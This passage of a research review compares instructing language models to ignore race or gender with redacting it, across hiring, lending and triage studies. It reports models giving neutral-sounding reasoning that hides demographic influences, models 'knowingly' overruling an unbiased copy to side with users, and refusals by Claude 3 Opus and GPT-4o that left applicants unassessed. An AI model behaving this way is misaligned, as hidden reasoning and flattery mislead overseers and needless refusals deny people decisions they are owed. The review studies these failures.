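Christian and Mazor, reviewing this research, note that people still struggle to simulate ignorance when experimenters explicitly tell them to overcome the difficulty. Incentives to pretend they don't know fail too, which is evidence against the idea that people simply aren't trying. Simulating ignorance may be hard partly because learning an answer also improves a person's knowledge of the subject. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found that people who estimated a quantity and then learned the true values of other, similar quantities showed hindsight bias about their original estimate. They also became better at estimating new quantities. To recover her original estimate, a person would have to undo everything she had learned, not just ignore a single number.

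Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replication attempts, lists a successful replication with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and failed ones in 2024 and 2025.

There is also evidence that people can correct for hindsight when asked. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found that people who knew the outcome first put its probability at 59% on average, then at 49% when asked to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome. That drop is about as large as the usual hindsight bias, so some of the bias may occur because people don't realize they are supposed to set their knowledge aside. But the average can be right even if individuals correct too much or too little.

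A related experiment provides better evidence that people can fail to follow a rule they accept. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated a 1988 study in which people judged the quality of a medical decision after learning whether it turned out well. Participants rated the same decision more highly after a good outcome, by 0.77 standard deviations when a patient had made it and 1.1 when a physician had. Even those who agreed that they should not consider the outcome showed this bias. Every group knew the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether good outcomes raised the ratings or bad outcomes lowered them.

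### Trying not to think of a white bear

Another possibility is that trying to ignore something makes people think about it more. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked people to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they thought of one. They thought of it more than once a minute. When the researchers then asked them to think about the bear, they did so more often than people who had been free to think about it from the start.

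Daniel Wegner proposed that suppressing a thought involves two processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other automatically checks for the unwanted thought, which keeps that thought easy to bring to mind. If a person is tired, hurried or busy with another task, the search falters while the checking continues.

This theory has had moderate support. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) analyzed 31 studies and found that the unwanted thought usually came back more strongly after people had tried to suppress it, an effect called rebound. People who were still suppressing the thought had it more often than people told to concentrate on it, but only if something else also demanded their attention. An earlier analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound. Individual attempts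 to replicate rebound have had mixed results, and a student experiment with 61 people, *The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect*, did not find it.

People also cannot count on suppression to make them forget. In *Suppression-induced forgetting*, a preregistered 2023 replication, 150 people who tried to suppress memories recalled them about as well as other memories. But PsyPost's *Rethinking thought suppression* describes a study in which participants who practiced suppressing thoughts about negative events remembered the events less well, with no rebound.

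Reading hundreds of résumés in a hurry puts a recruiter under the kind of pressure that makes suppression harder. But these experiments measured how often people thought of something, not whether it affected their decisions. A recruiter could forget an applicant's name after it had already affected her view of his work history, or she could keep the name in mind and correct for it accurately.

### Referees who learned about their bias

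The most encouraging evidence comes from professional basketball. Using data from 1991 to 2002, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that National Basketball Association referees were more likely to call fouls against players of a different race. The finding received wide press coverage in May 2007. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) looked at later games and found that the bias continued until the coverage and then disappeared.

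Brookings' *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* points out in its summary of the study that referees already had strong incentives to be impartial. If the coverage changed their behavior, people can reduce a bias even when they can see the attribute that causes it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can never remove a fact's influence. It fits the idea that they don't know how large that influence is, since the coverage gave referees evidence of a bias they may not have known they had.

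But the coverage also gave them a new motive, because other people could now check whether their calls were racially biased. A better test would be to tell some referees privately about their own records and leave others uninformed. The improvement may not be entirely due to the referees. In a 2013 version of the paper, Pope and colleagues wrote that the most likely explanation was a change in individual referees' decisions, but the published abstract of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* lists several possible mechanisms, including adjustments by players. The study also compares one league before and after a single event, so something else that changed around 2007 could have contributed.

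Referees make many similar decisions, and researchers can use the league's records to compare how often different crews penalize the same players. A recruiter rarely gets such feedback, because nobody sees what she would have decided about the same résumé under another name. An employer could test for bias by giving matched résumés to different recruiters, but it would need many decisions to estimate one person's bias with any confidence.

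## Language models told to ignore race or gender

Researchers have used thousands of cases to test whether language models ignore race or gender when told to. Early results suggested that a sentence or two against discrimination was nearly enough to prevent bias. Later tests found large biases despite similar instructions when the prompt looked more like one a real employer might write.

### Seventy invented decisions

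Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the broadest early tests, on the company's model Claude 2.0, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had a language model write 96 yes-or-no questions about invented people and kept 70. The questions covered decisions such as mortgages, parole, job offers, organ transplants and whether to go on a date, and a yes was always good for the person. The researchers then filled in each of the 70 questions with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts.

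Their discrimination score is a group's log-odds of a yes minus those of a baseline, a 60-year-old white man. If the baseline has a 50% chance of a yes, a group with a score of 1 has a 73% chance. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people of color, and disfavored people over 60. The race effects were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race.

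The researchers then added various instructions to the end of the prompt. Some said that it was really important not to discriminate, with "really" appearing once, twice or four times. Others ruled out affirmative action, or asked the model to think aloud about how to avoid bias before answering. Two of the most successful were:

- a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics
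- an explanation that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the full profile, with a request to imagine a redacted profile and decide as if the model had seen only that

Each brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The second asks the model to imagine what it would decide if it didn't know the person's race or gender. Christian and Mazor later asked GPT-4.1 to do much the same in their scholarship scenario, and it over-corrected.

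Tamkin and colleagues also checked that the instructions had left the decisions useful, since a model that approves everyone doesn't discriminate either. The decisions made under these two instructions had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones. This suggests that the model ranked cases in a similar order, but a correlation can't reveal a change that affects everyone equally, such as the model becoming stricter with every applicant by the same amount. The original decisions were also biased, and the experiment had no version without demographic details to serve as a better standard.

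The researchers warned that these results might not generalize. Rewriting the questions in a different style, such as an anxious and emotional one, changed the amount of discrimination about as much as switching between instructions did. They also noted that their cases were a paragraph long, and that longer documents such as résumés might give different results.

### Adding a company and a hiring target

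Karvonen and Marks tested the instructions on longer and more realistic prompts. They used more than 100 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

1. **Legal reminder.** Discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
2. **Both directions.** Demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, whether for or against historically disadvantaged groups. This wording came from Tamkin and colleagues.
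3. **Hidden assumptions.** The model should check whether each missing requirement is truly necessary or might needlessly exclude a protected group.
4. **Long statement.** Three paragraphs on equal opportunity warn that a language model might favor one group even with good intentions.

These instructions seemed to work in a plain prompt, as they had in 2023. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose to interview Black candidates than white candidates with the same résumés. The last four columns are for prompts with details about Meta.

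| Model | Plain prompt, average | Legal reminder | Both directions | Hidden assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
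| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The average gap across the four instructions reached about 12 points for Mistral's model. No wording was best for every model. With the legal reminder, GPT-4o had a gap of only 1.3 points, but Claude 4 Sonnet had its largest gap. Each figure comes from just over 200 pairs of decisions, so a difference of a few points between two wordings could be chance. The long statement is the most striking failure, because it described the bias and the models still showed it.

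Models interviewed nearly everyone in the plain prompt, which left little room for a gap, but this is at most part of the explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed about 79% of candidates in the plain prompt with the legal reminder, and its racial gap was 0.5 points. With Meta's details and the instruction about hidden assumptions, it interviewed about 82%, and the gap was 7.5 points.

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the language about diversity from Meta's careers page had encouraged models to favor Black and female candidates. When they deleted it, gaps of similar size remained. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used details from General Motors and from Palantir, which was hiring in Texas.

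With Meta's details, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision cut the average racial gap to nearly zero for Gemini, about 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 4 for GPT-4o. But when the researchers told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gaps rose to about 7, 8 and 5 points, respectively. Gender gaps were sometimes larger. In this selective setting, GPT-4o chose to interview 34.7% of the women and 21.6% of the men, whose résumés were the same, even though the prompt said that gender discrimination was illegal. The men's rate was 62% of the women's, and US regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

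The experiment shows that models given an instruction can still be heavily biased. But because every prompt contained one, it doesn't show how much difference the instructions made. They may have reduced a bigger bias, had no effect or even made the bias worse by drawing attention to race. The résumés also came from a single field, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

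### Mortgage applications

The best evidence in favor of instructions comes from a lending experiment that also tested a prompt without one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black or white, stated on a separate line) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer.

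The model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve a Black applicant than a white applicant with the same application. It also offered Black applicants rates that were 35 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). To put these gaps in familiar terms, the researchers converted them into credit scores:

- credit-score equivalent = (effect of race / effect of one standard deviation in credit score) × 61 points

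Raising the credit score by one standard deviation, 61 points, increased the chance of approval by 4.3 percentage points. Being Black lowered it by 8.5 percentage points, the same effect as a credit score about 120 points lower (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). For interest rates, the equivalent was only about 30 points. The approval figure is so large partly because GPT-4 Turbo approved about nine in ten applications and gave credit scores little weight. Across eight models, the average equivalent for approvals was about 52 points.

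The penalty was larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. That rate gap would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years on an average loan.

Bowen and colleagues then put the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. In a separate test, they told the model to comply with fair lending law instead. The legal figures in the table are approximate.

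| Instruction | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| "Use no bias" | about 0 | 14 basis points |
| Comply with fair lending law | 2.5 points | 25 basis points |

The first instruction, a few words that anyone can add, closed the approval gap completely at both low and high credit scores and removed about 60% of the rate gap. The remaining 14 basis points would cost a borrower about $10,000 over 30 years on a $334,000 loan at around 5%. The legal wording was less effective, although Tamkin and colleagues had found a legal wording to be among the best for Claude 2.0.

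An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), compares these decisions with a blinded baseline, in which the application did not state the applicant's race. Compared with that baseline, stating that an applicant was Black lowered the chance of approval by 7.7 percentage points and raised the interest rate by 30 basis points. Most of the gap therefore came from penalizing Black applicants rather than favoring white ones.

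The "use no bias" instruction lowered the rates offered to both groups, by about 11 basis points for white applicants and about 32 for Black applicants. The two sets of figures together put Black applicants' rates about 2 basis points below the original blinded baseline and white applicants' rates about 16 below it. The researchers did not try this on applications without a stated race, so the instruction may simply lower every rate.

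Bowen and colleagues tested the instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo, in a short, orderly prompt that resembles Tamkin's scenarios more than Karvonen and Marks's. The prompt also stated the applicant's race outright, which lenders rarely do. In a more realistic version, they replaced the stated race with names that most people perceive as Black or white. The gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approval and 10 basis points for the interest rate, but nobody tested whether an instruction would remove them. An instruction might work less well with names, because the model has to connect a name with race before it can recognize the bias it was told to avoid.

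Leaving race out also worked well in a related test on 1,000 approved loans that used the borrowers' actual races and credit scores. When the prompt stated race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for others with similar credit scores, debts and deposits. When the prompt omitted race, the difference was 5.5 basis points, which was not statistically significant. Black borrowers were no more likely to fall behind on their payments, so the higher rates did not reflect a higher risk.

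### A bias that changes direction

GPT-4 Turbo penalized Black mortgage applicants, while the models that Karvonen and Marks tested favored Black job candidates. An instruction that counters one of these biases could worsen the other in a model that has it.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared fourteen models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Gao, Jiang and Yan matched invented candidates with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. They ran a similar test for gender on thirteen of the models. The prompt asked the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no, and it gave no instruction about bias. The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favors Black or female candidates, and the flip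 rate is for the race test.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | −2.1 | −1.9 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 0.4 (not significant) | 5.8 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 0.2 (not significant) | 0.7 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.1 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) | 7.4% |
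| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.9% |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favored white candidates, by slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large US employers. Of the other thirteen models, four showed no significant difference and nine favored Black candidates, though the result for two of those nine was weak.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is small. GPT-5.4-mini's decisions were roughly even overall by race and gender, yet they changed in 7.4% of the race pairs, favoring the white name 871 times and the Black name 904 times. Some of these changes may be noise or reactions to particular names.

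Gao and colleagues describe the pattern as a reversal between generations and suggest that companies may have caused it by training models against old prejudices. This is plausible, but the older generation consists of a single model, and the other studies fit the idea poorly. Claude 2.0, from 2023, already favored Black people in Tamkin's scenarios. In April 2024, Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all eight suggested higher interest rates for Black mortgage applicants. The task seems to matter as well as the model's age, perhaps because models learn different associations from texts about mortgages than from texts about hiring.

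If an employer's instruction moved GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions 2 points toward Black candidates, it would nearly eliminate that model's bias. If the employer then switched to Llama-3.1-8B and the same instruction had the same effect, it would widen an existing gap in favor of Black candidates from 3 points to 5. This example is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues did not test any instructions.

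Two of Karvonen and Marks's four instructions forbade bias in both directions, but with either one, gaps of about 7 points or more remained in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

### Neutral reasons for biased decisions

If a model explained its decisions honestly, an employer could read the explanations and catch any failure to follow the instruction to ignore race or gender. Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasoning in settings where models were clearly biased, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. Neither method found an explanation that mentioned either.

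A model's reasoning is text that it generates, and that text may leave out factors that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks suggest that how informative the reasoning is depends on the task. A model may need to write out the steps of a hard calculation to get the right answer, so those steps are likely to be informative. But it can screen a résumé without writing out steps, and almost any résumé could support either a favorable or an unfavorable account.

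Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for hidden influences more systematically. They tested seven models (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4) on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their method has three main steps:

1. A language model reads a few cases and proposes facts that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion.
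2. It writes two versions of each case, one that emphasizes the fact and one that removes or reverses it, and the tested model decides on both.
3. If the fact shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount, another model checks the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. The influence counts as hidden if the reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of them.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

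All the hidden gender biases the researchers found favored women, and all the hidden racial biases favored minorities. In hiring, the effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points. An instruction that mentioned only race and gender would probably not prevent some of the other hidden influences. QwQ-32B favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it, and both Gemma models favored loan applications written in a formal tone. These results depend on language models, which wrote the paired cases and judged the reasoning. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed facts because the rewritten cases might have changed something else as well.

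Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, because it often discussed demographics openly. On one question about race, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it would note an applicant's background and then call it irrelevant. This does not prove compliance, since a model can call a fact irrelevant and still be influenced by it. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, left about as many influences on its loan decisions unmentioned as a similar model without that training.

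A model's statements of principle are no more reliable. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that it relied on "objective criteria and general principles of finance". Claude 3 Opus often declined to assess applications that stated the applicant was Black, explaining that lending decisions should not depend on race. Even after up to ten attempts, it gave a usable answer for only 74% of those applications, compared with nearly 100% of those that said the applicant was white. In a real bank, the refusals would have delayed Black applicants and hardly any white ones, even though the explanation sounds fair.

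An employer or lender that relies on an instruction to ignore race or gender can run paired tests of the full prompt it plans to use, with and without the instruction. It would need to repeat the tests whenever it changes the prompt or the model, because a company description or a limit on interviews can bring a bias back.

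## Removal and instruction tested on the same cases

Most experiments on language models, such as Karvonen and Marks's, test only one of the two strategies. Three studies from 2026 tested both on the same cases. One used everyday yes-or-no decisions, one used Japanese job applications and one used emergency room triage.

### Everyday decisions

Christian and Mazor based their 65 scenarios on the 70 that Tamkin and colleagues had published, but first had to repair them. A language model had written every demographic version of the originals, and it changed other words along with race and gender. In a scenario about joining the military, a 60-year-old Hispanic woman was described as "young" and a Hispanic man of the same age as "old". After Christian and Mazor removed the words for race, 91% of the sets of prompts that should have been identical still differed. Some of the discrimination that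 Tamkin's team measured may therefore reflect differences in wording.

Each repaired scenario is a template in which only race, gender and the matching grammar change. This gives 520 prompts, not counting the blinded versions. The researchers compared three instructions, and the table shows how far the models' answers were from the blinded baseline under each one, in logits (the unit of log-odds).

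| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

If the blinded version of a case has a 10% chance of a yes, upward shifts of 3.85, 4.64 and 9.24 logits raise it to 84%, 92% and 99.9%. But if the blinded version already has a 99.9% chance, a shift of 3.85 raises it only to 99.998%. Because a nearly certain model can move several logits without changing its decision, we cannot tell from the size of these shifts how many people would have received a different answer.

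The instructions did better on differences between groups, which mostly shrank. But both models still favored Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. The gap between groups can also shrink while the distance from the baseline grows. In an invented example, the blinded version has log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance.

| | Man | Woman | Gap | Average distance from baseline |
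|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 (73%) | 3 (95%) | 2 | 2 |
| With an instruction | 5 (99%) | 5 (99%) | 0 | 5 |

The instruction in this example makes the model treat men and women alike by approving nearly everyone. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. Both models were more likely to say yes when Christian and Mazor told them to ignore race and gender than when they were given the blinded text.

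It isn't clear that race and gender caused this shift. For any one case,

- shift from the baseline = effect of race and gender under the instruction + effect of the instruction's own wording

A sentence about discrimination might make a model more generous to everyone, including people whose race and gender it doesn't know. Adding the same sentence to the blinded text, where there is nothing to ignore, would test this. Christian and Mazor report no such test, so the rise from 3.85 to 4.64 does not show that the instruction made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to race and gender. The 3.85 figure is safer evidence because the blinded and unblinded prompts behind it ended with the same question.

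The comparison between men and women is also safer, because both received the same instruction, so a general shift toward yes largely cancels out. By that comparison, instructions helped somewhat on average, but in some cases they reversed the bias. In the scholarship scenario, one instruction turned GPT-4.1 from favoring men to favoring women. Qwen went the other way, from slightly favoring women (by 0.22 logits) to favoring men (by 1.19) when told not to discriminate.

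### Redacting within the same conversation

Someone who has already pasted an application into a chat might ask the model to remove race and gender, then to decide from the redacted text. Christian and Mazor tested this too. They showed each model the full scenario and asked for a rewrite without race or gender. So that a poor rewrite wouldn't spoil the test, they inserted a correct one as if the model had written it. They then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the redacted version.

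Race and gender no longer made a statistically significant difference to either model's answers. But Qwen's answers differed from the blinded baseline by 3.81 logits and GPT-4.1's by 7.25, about twice GPT-4.1's difference with no instruction. GPT-4.1 had become more likely to say yes, and Qwen more likely to say no.

The original text stays in the conversation, so the model still processes it along with the redacted version. That may explain the difference, but the rewriting request and the long instruction after it could also have shifted the answers. Either way, a user who wants the decision a redacted case would get should open a new conversation and paste in only the redacted text.

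### Asking a blinded copy

Self-blinding automates that last step. In Christian and Mazor's version it works like this:

1. The model receives the full case and a tool that sends a message to a fresh copy of itself.
2. If the model decides to use the tool, it writes the message, ideally the same case and question without race or gender.
3. The copy answers, having seen only that message.
4. The model reads the copy's answer and gives its own, which may be different.

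The models almost never used the tool unless an instruction gave them a reason to, and a general request not to discriminate was not enough.

| Instruction | Qwen used the tool | GPT-4.1 used the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 8% | 35% |

The models' messages to the copy were often flawed. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen stated the person's gender outright in 16% of its messages and race in 8%, and it left gendered pronouns in most of its messages. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its messages under the same instruction, but in only 18% when asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. Sometimes a model described the case but left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.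 GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and about two thirds of those messages contained no gendered pronoun, so only about 16% of cases could have received a properly blinded answer.

Christian and Mazor therefore tested the final step separately. When given a correctly redacted message and the copy's reply, both models nearly always followed the reply. Their answers were closer to the blinded baseline under each of the three instructions than with no instruction, and no demographic group had a significant advantage.

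This shows that the models will accept a blinded answer, but not that they can reliably obtain one. An employer could get the same benefit by redacting the case with ordinary software and never sending the model the original. Self-blinding adds a record that anyone can read, showing what the model sent to its copy and when it overruled the copy's reply.

That record showed a bias in the experiment on disputes, where the models had to ignore which side the user was on. The copy knew the two parties only by letters, such as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it sided with the user and 76% when it didn't, and Qwen's figures were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had an unbiased answer and overruled it more often when it went against the user. The models were clearly still biased after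 seeing the unbiased answer, but this need not be intentional. The user's side was still in the prompt and could have influenced the decision to overrule the copy in the same way that it influenced the original answer.

### Names on Japanese résumés

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested both strategies on a single cue, the candidate's first name. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert 60 real, anonymized résumés from finance and healthcare to the *rirekisho*, Japan's standard résumé format. Five models then scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 men's names and 12 women's names, all with the surname Sato. The scoring covered two jobs in each field, such as doctor and nurse.

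Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. This would happen if the woman's name scored one point higher in one pair out of six and the other pairs tied.

The instruction, in Japanese like the rest of the prompt, told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. It reduced the gap by 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 0.068 points, about 40% of the gap, to an increase of 0.021. The instruction may therefore have helped modestly, but it left most of the bias in place. The researchers tried only one wording.

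The redaction test used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that finds personal details in text. It replaced every name with the bracketed label "private person". Among the four models in this comparison, the gap shrank by 0.135 points from 0.139. Scores otherwise hardly changed.

Redaction was bound to do better than the instruction in this test because the name was the only sign of gender. Without it, the male and female versions of each résumé were identical, so any remaining difference in their scores was noise. The models gave different scores to 17% of these identical pairs, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that should make answers most repeatable. Real résumés also contain subtler cues, as Tan and colleagues point out, and this experiment doesn't show how well redaction works on those. The test was also unusually easy for the instruction, which named the one cue that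 mattered, but the instruction still achieved little.

In studies of language models as judges, the effect of removing a label depended heavily on whether the label was the only cue. Models that grade other models' answers tend to prefer their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical answers with the authors either hidden or named. Hiding the authors did not remove the preference, and naming them weakened it by only about 8%, which suggests that the judges were responding to features such as style and formatting. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so the sets had no writing style. When the source was hidden, the models no longer preferred their own selections.

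### When a redaction mark causes a refusal

Hoffstedde and colleagues excluded GPT-4o from the redaction results because it refused to score 42% of the résumés with the "private person" label. They attribute this to a conflict with the model's safety filter. The refused résumés may have differed from the others, so the remaining 58% might not have given a fair comparison. In a real hiring system, refusals on this scale would leave many candidates without a score for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

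The researchers tried only one label. A phrase like "the applicant" might have caused fewer refusals, because it reads as ordinary text and doesn't suggest that the prompt contains private data. Christian and Mazor's blinded scenarios use this kind of wording, such as "the claimant" and "they".

Explaining the redaction to the model may not help much. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-4o mini that the text had been anonymized did not consistently improve its scores on three sets of test questions. The experiment measured the quality of answers, not refusals. An automatic redactor can also remove too much. In a question about what causes a solar eclipse, the redactor replaced the names of heavenly bodies with numbered location labels. An employer should therefore check a sample of redacted files for both lost information and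 missed names.

### Emergency triage

Triage nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care. Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions from a Boston hospital's records. Each description gave a real patient's complaint, vital signs and medications. The two versions in a pair differed only in the patient's gender and invented first name.

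Five models assigned a level to each patient under several prompts. One was an ordinary request, and another added a fairness instruction to use only clinical signs of severity and not to let age, gender, race or name influence the level. To test redaction, the researchers used the ordinary request but deleted the patient's name, gender and age.

The table shows flip rates and the net disadvantage to women, which is calculated from the study's figures. The net disadvantage is the share of pairs in which the model rated the woman as less urgent, minus the share in which it rated the man as less urgent. A negative number means men did worse.

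| Model | Flip rate, ordinary | Flip rate, instruction | Flip rate, redacted | Net, ordinary | Net, instruction | Net, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 0.5 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
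| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Once name, gender and age are removed, both versions of a pair are word-for-word identical, so every flip in the redacted column is noise. This makes flip rates a misleading measure of redaction. By that measure, redaction appeared to work very well for Gemini, help GPT-4.1-Nano, do almost nothing for DeepSeek and Mistral, and make Nemotron worse. But Nemotron gave different answers to the same text 63.5% of the time, and DeepSeek's flip rate could not fall much below 12% because it gives different answers to identical text roughly that often.

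Noise is about equally likely to favor either sex, so it mostly cancels out in the net figures. These show a real bias in DeepSeek, which rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man. In chest pain cases, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. The fairness instruction barely changed DeepSeek's overall bias, while redaction removed it. Net figures of half a point or less are probably noise, since Mistral had one that large on identical texts.

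The instruction raised the flip rates of GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral to over 34%. Young and Matthews suggest that it may have drawn the models' attention to demographics. This fits GPT-4.1-Nano, which went from treating the sexes almost equally to putting men at a disadvantage of 4.2 points. It fits Mistral less well, because Mistral's net figure stayed below one point. The instruction may simply have made Mistral's answers less consistent. Running the same instructed prompts twice would show whether it did, but the researchers repeated identical prompts only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 answers changed.

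Some separate evidence suggests that mentioning something in order to forbid it can influence a model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told not to mention a concept never named it, but their writing was slightly closer in meaning to the concept than when the prompt didn't involve it. The experiment measured writing rather than decisions.

Both strategies reduced accuracy. The next table shows how well the models agreed with the levels the hospital's nurses had assigned, measured by weighted kappa. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

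| Model | Ordinary | Instruction | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 0.431 | 0.456 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.208 |

Redaction barely reduced Gemini's agreement with the nurses but cut Nemotron's by about half. Part of the loss may come from removing age, which nurses have good reason to consider. The instruction also told the models to disregard age, and it reduced agreement for every model except Gemini. However, nurses are an imperfect standard, because other research has found that they too underrate the urgency of women's conditions.

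Young and Matthews also tried removing name and gender while keeping age, and concluded that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias against women. This doesn't follow, because the two patients in a pair are the same age, so their redacted descriptions would still be identical. The test compared each redacted case with the named original, which measures how much the redaction changed the answer, not whether the model treats men and women differently.

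### What the three comparisons establish

| Study | Effect of the instruction | Effect of removal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and Mazor: 65 decisions, 2 models | Smaller gaps between groups, but answers further from the blinded baseline | Serves as the baseline; models mostly accept a blinded copy's answer | The instruction's wording may have shifted every answer |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues: 60 résumés, 5 models | No significant change in the gender gap | Gap almost gone; GPT-4o refused 42% of cases | The name was the only gender cue |
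| Young and Matthews: 9,346 pairs of patients, 5 models | Less bias in one model, a new bias against men in another | No systematic gender gap; lower accuracy, especially in one model | Removal also took out age |

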